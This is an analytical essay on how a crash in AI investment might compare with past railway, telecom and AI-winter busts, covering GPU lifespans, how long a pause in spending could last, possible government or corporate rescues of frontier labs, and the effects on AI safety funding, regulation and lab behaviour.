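In both periods governments paid for most of the research, and few AI products earned much, although companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s. Haigh thinks the field was so vulnerable because researchers had no commercial products and had to persuade a few rich sponsors that success was close. AI companies now have paying customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 20 times the federal AI budget for all of 1988, adjusted for inflation. Losing one sponsor couldn't stop the whole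 field today, but AI companies also need far more money.

### Five points of comparison

The railway and telecom booms resemble today's AI boom more closely in how investors paid for them, though not in what they built.

| | Railways and telecom | AI in the 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the main assets | Decades | A few years | Chips 3–9 years, buildings about 20 |
| Who bears the losses | Shareholders and bondholders | Companies, startup investors and taxpayers | Shareholders, lenders and suppliers |
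| Size of investment | 7.3% of British output (railways, 1847) | About 0.02% of US output (expert systems, 1985) | Almost 1% of world output |
| Paying customers | Many, but too few to cover the cost | Few | Many, and growing fast |
| Improvement without new investment | Some, such as more data on each fiber | Yes, as computers got cheaper | Better methods, but chips might improve more slowly |

How long a pause lasts could depend on who bears the losses. Alphabet's shareholders can't take their money back from the company, so its managers could keep building through a bad year. But lenders can refuse to make new loans, which even strong companies now need. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's cash flow was minus $35 billion in the latest quarter.

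The best comparison of size with 2000 uses a broad measure, US investment in software and information processing. According to Jefferies, this reached 5.35% of GDP in September 2026, above the previous record of 4.46% in December 2000. The figure includes most ordinary business software, so it isn't a measure of AI spending. If investment returned to its 2000 share of GDP, it would fall by 17%, slightly more than the 14% it fell after the dot-com crash.

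Jefferies also credits AI spending with 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in US GDP over the past year. The net contribution is probably smaller, because many of the chips are imported. Still, a sharp cut in AI spending would weaken the economy, which would reduce demand for AI.

The size of the peak matters because a pause ends only when spending passes it. Investors could fairly easily return to spending almost 1% of world output. If spending kept growing 70% a year, it would be more than 4% of world output by 2029, and a crash then could lead to a much longer pause.

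Paying customers are the strongest reason to expect a shorter pause than the second AI winter. Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. Some of that money comes from AI labs spending their investors' cash, and much of it pays for ordinary computing. British railways had plenty of customers in the 1850s too, but investors stayed away because the lines earned too little. People would probably keep using AI after a crash, but investors would also need to expect a good return before putting in more money.

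The prospects for improvement without new investment look worse than they did in the 1980s. James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition at a university that DARPA funded, then at IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. Their company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program for continuous speech in 1997, when ordinary desktop computers had become fast enough. Buyers with no interest in AI had paid for those faster computers.

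Today AI companies pay for much of the progress in the chips they use. Data centers supplied 93% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, so a collapse in orders would leave it with much less to spend on new designs. If chips improved by only 15% a year instead of 30%, a flat budget would buy 22% less computing power after two years than it otherwise would. Researchers would still find better methods, but nobody knows how fast they could do so without more compute, as the estimates of algorithmic progress showed.

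### How long AI chips stay useful

AI chips usually still work when their owners retire them. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight years.

A widely quoted GPU failure rate of 9% a year comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days, but a restart fixes most memory errors. Staff at one US supercomputing center replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure is rough because it comes from two broken cards.

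How long a chip can earn good money is harder to say. In 2026 the evidence favored a long life:

- From January to mid-October, rents rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. Even the A100, a 2020 model, cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.
- CoreWeave signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.
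- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier (Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).
- Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that what people once thought was a four-year cycle is probably eight years or more, as Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports. He was selling the chips, of course.

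These prices reflect a shortage, however. On September 7, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour and a B200 cost $6.75, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second, so customers paid about as much per operation on either chip. That wouldn't last if they could get all the new chips they wanted, because old chips use more electricity for the same work.

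GPU rents fell when supply caught up with demand in 2025. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* reported in December of that year that H100 rents had dropped 64%. An owner who had planned on the higher rent could have gone bankrupt before rents recovered in 2026.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued in the same month that resale prices didn't support a chip life of five or six years. One reason was that running used chips takes power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that would be selling. Chip rents rose in 2026, but the argument was about a glut, and it would apply fully in a crash, when all these companies would have spare chips at once.

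Lenders seem to agree about resale. CoreWeave's lenders treat its chips as losing value evenly over six years and being worth nothing after that, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Owners disagree about how long the equipment will last. Meta assumes 5.5 years for most of its servers, while Amazon cut its assumption for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

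Old chips might keep some customers even in a glut. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and that demand for them can keep older chips useful. Customers who had to save money after a crash might well switch to such models. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it benefits from interest in this market.

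Three to six years therefore seems a fair estimate of how long a chip stays profitable while better chips keep arriving. In a long pause, fewer better chips would arrive, so owners might run their old ones for eight or nine years.

### What a long pause would leave behind

An extreme example shows how this differs from railways. Suppose AI companies bought chips in 2026 as planned and then bought none. About 60% of the world's AI compute would be less than a year old, because purchases have grown so fast. The table shows how much would still be in use later, and assumes that 2% of the railway wears out each year.

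| | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| Chips that last 8 years | Nearly all | 96% | None |
| Chips that last 5 years | 87% | None | None |
| Chips that last 3 years | None | None | None |

Britain's railway lines of the 1840s carried passengers for decades after investors had lost interest. AI chips would not last that long. After ten years without buying chips, AI companies would have almost nothing left to run a model on, so they would have to keep buying them just to serve their existing customers.

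Short chip lifespans partly help investors, though, because a glut disappears as chips are retired. Suppose a crash left twice as much compute as customers would pay for, and use then grew 10% a year. A fiber network with the same excess capacity and growth would take about seven years to fill. With no new chip purchases, compute would become scarce in the fourth year if chips lasted five years, and in the sixth if they lasted eight. If use grew 50% a year, it would catch up with supply in less than two years, and chip lifespan would hardly matter.

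Buildings and power connections would survive a ten-year pause. In the earlier example of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data center, they account for $15 billion, so an owner with an empty data center could restart for 30% less than a newcomer would pay. The time saved might matter more, because chips take months to buy and a very large data center takes years to build. Some buildings would need new cooling first, since each generation of chips uses more power in the same space.

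### How long a pause might last

The length of a pause depends on how far spending falls and how fast it grows afterward:

years from low point to old peak = ln(1 ÷ share of spending left) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

World chip sales grew about 15% a year from their low in 2001 until they passed their old peak in 2004. The table uses growth of 15% to 30% a year and adds one year for the fall itself. The sizes of the falls are assumptions.

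| What happens | Fall in spending | Time from peak to new peak | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies keep spending | 20% | 2–3 years | US information equipment and software after 2008 (2 years) |
| Debt markets close | 50% | 4–6 years | Chip sales after 2000 (4 years); British railways after 1839 (6 years) |
| AI also disappoints | 80% | 7–13 years or more | British railways after 1847 (over 20 years); the second AI winter (about 20 years) |

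In the first case, the hyperscalers pay for their plans mostly from operating cash and the other buyers halve their orders, which would cut Nvidia's data center sales by about a fifth. The recovery after 2008 is a good parallel only if AI companies have not overspent, since businesses then had not.

In the second case, hyperscalers can't get new loans and cut their spending by a fifth, while nearly all other buyers stop ordering. Total spending would fall by roughly half. A less severe credit squeeze would mean a shorter pause. But American railroads, which also relied on debt, took ten years to recover after 1871, so losing access to debt could do more damage than the table suggests.

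The third case requires customers as well as lenders to lose interest, or competition to push prices so low that nobody can earn a return on new data centers. AI is unlikely to disappoint its users now, as expert systems did, because its revenue is growing rapidly. It is easier to imagine AI disappointing only its investors, as British railways did.

Senator describes similar endings for an AI boom. Expectations can collapse, as they did for expert systems, or settle gradually at a realistic level. They can also prove justified, which Senator calls an "explosion". Expectations for the internet proved justified, but only after its investors went through a crash. So a pause of several years wouldn't rule out AI changing the economy later.

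None of these cases covers a war over Taiwan, after which buyers might have money but few chips to spend it on.

Even the best-supported range depends on very few examples. Spending regained its peak within six years in three of the six cases in the earlier table of funding pauses. Even if those six were a random sample of technology busts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. They aren't, because historians study the famous busts, and three of the six come from the same crash in 2000. The two AI winters add little, since one may not have happened and neither involved an industry with large revenue. The order of the three cases in the table is therefore much more reliable than the number of years in each.

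## Who would pay if private investors stopped, and what would that mean for AI safety?

If outside investors stopped paying, a frontier lab could turn to a parent company with profits from other businesses, or to a government. A few parent companies could pay for years. The US government could probably keep one lab open, but it has never put nearly enough money into technology companies to replace private investment in AI.

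### Which companies could support a lab

Running one lab costs much less than building data centers for the whole industry. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The five hyperscalers' operations bring in an average of about $160 billion a year each, so a typical one could pay a bill that size with about a third of its operating cash. (Oracle couldn't, because it earns far less than the other four.)

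| Company | Link to a frontier lab | Could it pay for a lab without outside money? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Held about 27% of OpenAI in January 2026 | Yes, while its other businesses do well |
| Alphabet | Owns Google DeepMind | Yes, if it built less for other customers |
| Meta | Owns Meta Superintelligence Labs | Yes, if it built less overall |
| Amazon | Supplies Anthropic with compute | Probably, with larger cuts elsewhere |
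| SpaceX | Owns SpaceXAI | Not on the scale it plans |

Microsoft would be the obvious buyer if OpenAI ran out of money. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, recalls that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. After a takeover, those payments would come from Microsoft's own subsidiary, so Microsoft would lose the sales it had been counting on.

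Shareholders would still bear the cost. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, says in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* that most AI spending comes from very rich companies that can afford to lose the money. But the economist Ryan Cummings argues in Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, that if a company spends $400 billion and gets back $50 billion, its shareholders have lost $350 billion, even if it borrowed nothing. Using its own earnings protects the company from bankruptcy but doesn't make the investment any better.

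Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they often can't make managers stop spending on AI. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta. Alphabet announced during the autumn sell-off that it planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. If managers did give in, they would probably cut spending on data centers for other companies before spending on their own labs. That would help Google DeepMind and hurt Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google.

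### The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the federal government could guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop, she replied, "Exactly." She took it back that night. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that other officials said the idea was not under consideration.

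Friar had said that a guarantee would make loans cheaper and larger. In a crash, the size of the loans would matter more. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data center, cutting the interest rate on $35 billion of chips from 10% to 5% lowers the yearly payment by 12%, from $9.2 billion to $8.1 billion. But if a guarantee restored the terms lenders offered neoclouds in the summer of 2026, before the sell-off, a neocloud could buy at least twice as many chips with the same amount of its own money.

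OpenAI had also asked for public support in writing, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Altman. Nine days before Friar spoke, the company asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for US manufacturers, including makers of electrical grid equipment.

Altman had rejected guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centers, so he didn't strictly contradict the request. Warren replied that OpenAI would benefit greatly from support for the whole industry. If the tax credit applied to the full cost of a $50 billion data center, taxpayers would pay $17.5 billion, whether or not there was a crash.

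### Public stakes and contracts

The US government already owns parts of several companies. In 2025 it bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The Pentagon also gave AI contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that year, each worth up to $200 million, which is what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every day and a half in 2026.

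If private AI spending fell by half from roughly $1 trillion a year, the government would have to spend $500 billion a year to replace the lost half, more than 50 times what it paid for its Intel stake. Keeping OpenAI in business would cost much less, about $44 billion a year if its losses stayed at the third-quarter rate.

In 2026 OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake, then worth nearly $43 billion. OpenAI would be giving the shares away, so the deal would bring it no cash. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that a government that owned shares would have a reason to rescue the company later. The government's stake in Intel had grown to $67 billion by July 2026, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, and that success may make officials keener on such deals.

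Governments can also help without spending much. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call this a covert bailout. Their examples include easier permits for power lines, looser rules for data center debt, and limits on companies' liability for cyberattacks. Calling all of this a bailout seems an exaggeration, since faster permits would also help financially healthy companies. Looser debt rules are more worrying, because they could spread the losses from a crash to more lenders.

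### What the new Congress could stop

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of them already oppose rescuing AI companies. In October, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution to let failing AI companies go bankrupt and give federal help to workers instead. Maxine Waters, one of the resolution's two leaders, is in line to chair the House committee that oversees banks. Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

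These resolutions would not have the force of law, but Congress can block new spending by not voting for it. Emergency lending is harder to block. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, explains that the Federal Reserve needs only the Treasury secretary's approval, and that the Treasury has its own fund, which it can use if the president agrees. A 2010 law stops the Federal Reserve from using emergency lending to rescue a single failing company, but the Fed can still support a whole market, as it did in 2020. If it supported corporate bonds in general, hyperscalers could borrow again without an explicit AI bailout.

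President Trump might well veto a law restricting these powers, since he sees AI as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some conservatives also oppose a bailout, so an override isn't impossible. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, argues that competition with China should not justify unlimited support for companies that borrowed too much.

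### Should a government rescue a lab?

Albergotti argues against a government rescuing a failing lab because technology companies are not like banks. When a lab fails, its researchers move to other companies, which may even be useful. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because AI companies have since borrowed much more and a large default could spread to banks. But a government can protect the financial system without saving the lab.

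The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks a backstop would follow naturally if the US really must beat China. But chips still work after their owner goes bankrupt, so a government worried about China could let a lab's shareholders lose everything and make sure that someone kept the data centers running. Sacks argued that the US has at least five major frontier labs, so others would replace one that failed. That holds if one lab fails, but not if a crash cuts off funding to all of them at once.

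Warren's main objection is that it would be unfair for taxpayers to cover the losses while employees and investors kept the gains. OpenAI was on course to spend $6 billion on employees' shares in 2025. A government could meet part of this objection by taking a stake in the company in return for its money, as the US did with General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG in the financial crisis.

### Would China gain from an American crash?

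Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash would weaken the US lead in technology in the long run. Chinese AI developers get money from the state as well as from private investors, so a crash on Wall Street would hurt them less. American labs might raise prices and turn to military customers. Chinese companies could then offer poorer countries cheap models that anyone can download, and those countries would find it expensive to switch later.

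Chatham House thought AI models were reaching a plateau, but the models kept improving through 2026. A crash could happen for other reasons, such as high interest rates, so the rest of the argument is still worth answering.

A shortage of chips would be the main obstacle to Chinese labs catching up after a US funding crash. IFP estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. If a crash slowed the growth of American compute to 43% a year while Chinese labs doubled theirs every year, the gap would still be about eightfold after two years, and China would need more than eight years to close it. More state funding wouldn't help much if Chinese labs couldn't get enough advanced chips.

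Chinese buyers might be able to get more chips from abroad. In December 2025, Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Nvidia would probably seek those sales harder if its American customers stopped buying. But some members of Congress are pushing for tighter export controls.

But China could gain customers without getting more chips, because people can run downloadable Chinese models on machines in their own countries, and a crash might make those machines cheap to rent. Chatham House therefore makes a more convincing case about whose models the world would use than about who would build the best ones.

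### More time for research and law

If AI improved more slowly, safety researchers and lawmakers would have longer to prepare for each new generation of models, which would help them. Nat Purser, of a nonprofit that supports audits of AI developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

But by the earlier estimates, halving AI spending for two years would delay progress by only about 5 to 18 months, less than the two-year term of a single Congress. That could help lawmakers finish a bill they had already started, but they would probably struggle to build a new regulator in that time.

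Safety researchers would also need money and chips during the pause. Safety teams inside labs often use the same machines as other researchers, and a lab short of cash might take chips away from both. Safety researchers outside the labs could rent idle chips cheaply, as long as their donors could still pay.

### Safety budgets that depend on AI shares

Many of those donors got rich from technology companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how much AI safety groups rely on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose largest backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The groups may soon also rely on Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

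The value of that pledge changes with Anthropic's share price. It was worth nearly $80 billion in October 2026, according to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and $112 billion a month later at the listing price, though the founders had not promised anything more. They can also withdraw the pledge, according to Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so a crash before then could wipe out much of the money before it reached any charity.

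Even if Anthropic's shares fell 90%, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $11 billion, nearly three times what Coefficient Giving had given to all causes by early 2026. Much of the founders' money may go to causes other than AI safety, though. The groups most at risk are probably those hiring people now because they expect the money later.

Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and charities lost grants they had been promised. Some also had to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not have to be returned, even if the whole industry collapsed. Charities could also keep larger reserves, and donors could sell some shares early.

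### Would people still believe the warnings?

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht worries more about credibility than money. People who warn about advanced AI have earned politicians' trust partly by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people expected. If share prices crashed, politicians might decide they had been wrong, even if AI kept improving. Safety laws would suffer most, because the case for them often depends on AI becoming far more powerful. Populist politicians could then push through cruder rules.

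Concern about AI has so far persisted through the autumn sell-off, which is encouraging, though the sell-off was only a small test. AP reported on December 4 that warnings about AI were getting louder, even though chip shares had lost almost half their value. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice in November. But no major lab had failed, and people could see that the models were still improving. The reaction could be very different if OpenAI went bankrupt.

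Leicht advises people who had tied their message to rapid progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining that they never predicted share prices would only annoy politicians. Silence may be good politics, but it would also let them avoid admitting real mistakes. A critic of the AI safety movement, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, expects some of its members to explain away a crash, perhaps by saying that their safety work had slowed AI down. Safety advocates would be more believable if they said now which events would change their minds. Two years without better models should be one of them, though a fall in Nvidia's shares probably shouldn't.

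Leicht also thinks a small crash could do some good, because politicians might pay less attention to the latest products and more to the powerful models that labs use internally.

### Fewer companies, or governments, in control

A crash would probably leave fewer companies building frontier AI, because those with rich parent companies could buy the others' chips and hire their staff. For example, if Google had taken over all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, its share of the five largest labs' compute would have risen from 26% to 45%.

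More than 80% of AI deployments already depend on three companies' models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that one fault could cause losses at many businesses at once, and mergers would make that worse. But three labs could agree on safety rules more easily than five, and regulators would have fewer to inspect. A lab with fewer rivals might also feel less need to rush.

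Government ownership would concentrate power in a different way. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, which would give the public voting rights and board seats. A government could use those votes to insist on better safety testing, but also to get military or surveillance systems built. It might also be lenient with a company whose profits it shared.

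The government can influence a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the board directly. A lab that depended on the government for cash would find it much harder to refuse such a request.

### Would struggling labs cut corners?

A lab that is short of money has a strong reason to release a new model early. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion, delaying it two months for extra tests would cost about $1.4 billion in revenue. Anthropic can easily afford that from its cash reserves, but a lab with two months of cash left might not survive the delay.

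Anthropic has some legal protection against this pressure. A separate trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the board must weigh the company's social mission as well as its profits. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could dissolve it together in a dispute over delaying a model. They might be more tempted if the share price had just collapsed.

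Plenty of funding doesn't guarantee safety either. Before the sell-off, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. During a boom, labs may rush because they fear falling behind. After a crash, they might rush because they need revenue, but they would also have fewer chips for building more dangerous models, so it isn't clear which is worse. The riskiest case may be a lab that already has a powerful unreleased model when its funding stops, since selling access to it would be the quickest way to raise cash.

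### An unplanned pause and an agreed one

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown after Coxon resigned. He later compared it to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that can do 200, and using the spare capacity to build the model properly. A funding collapse would also slow labs down, but it would leave them no spare capacity for building models properly.

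| | Funding collapse | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when it starts | Nobody | Companies or governments |
| Who slows down | Mostly labs that need outside money | Everyone who keeps to the agreement |
| What happens to research chips | Labs use many of them to serve customers | Labs can use more of them for safety research |
| When it ends | When investors return | Ideally, when labs have met safety conditions |

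One advantage of a collapse is that it doesn't need anyone's consent. A lab that refused to sign an agreement would still have to slow down if it couldn't pay for chips. But Google and Microsoft could keep going, and so could state-funded labs in China. Labs without rich backers would slow the most, whether or not they were the most dangerous.

The restart could also be very fast. In the earlier model of a two-year halving, the world's stock of compute grows 40% in the second year of the pause and more than doubles in the third year of the recovery. Developers could reuse empty buildings and power connections, and researchers might have found better methods during the pause. Lawmakers would have little reason to hurry while investment was low, so they could easily still be debating the rules when the next boom began.
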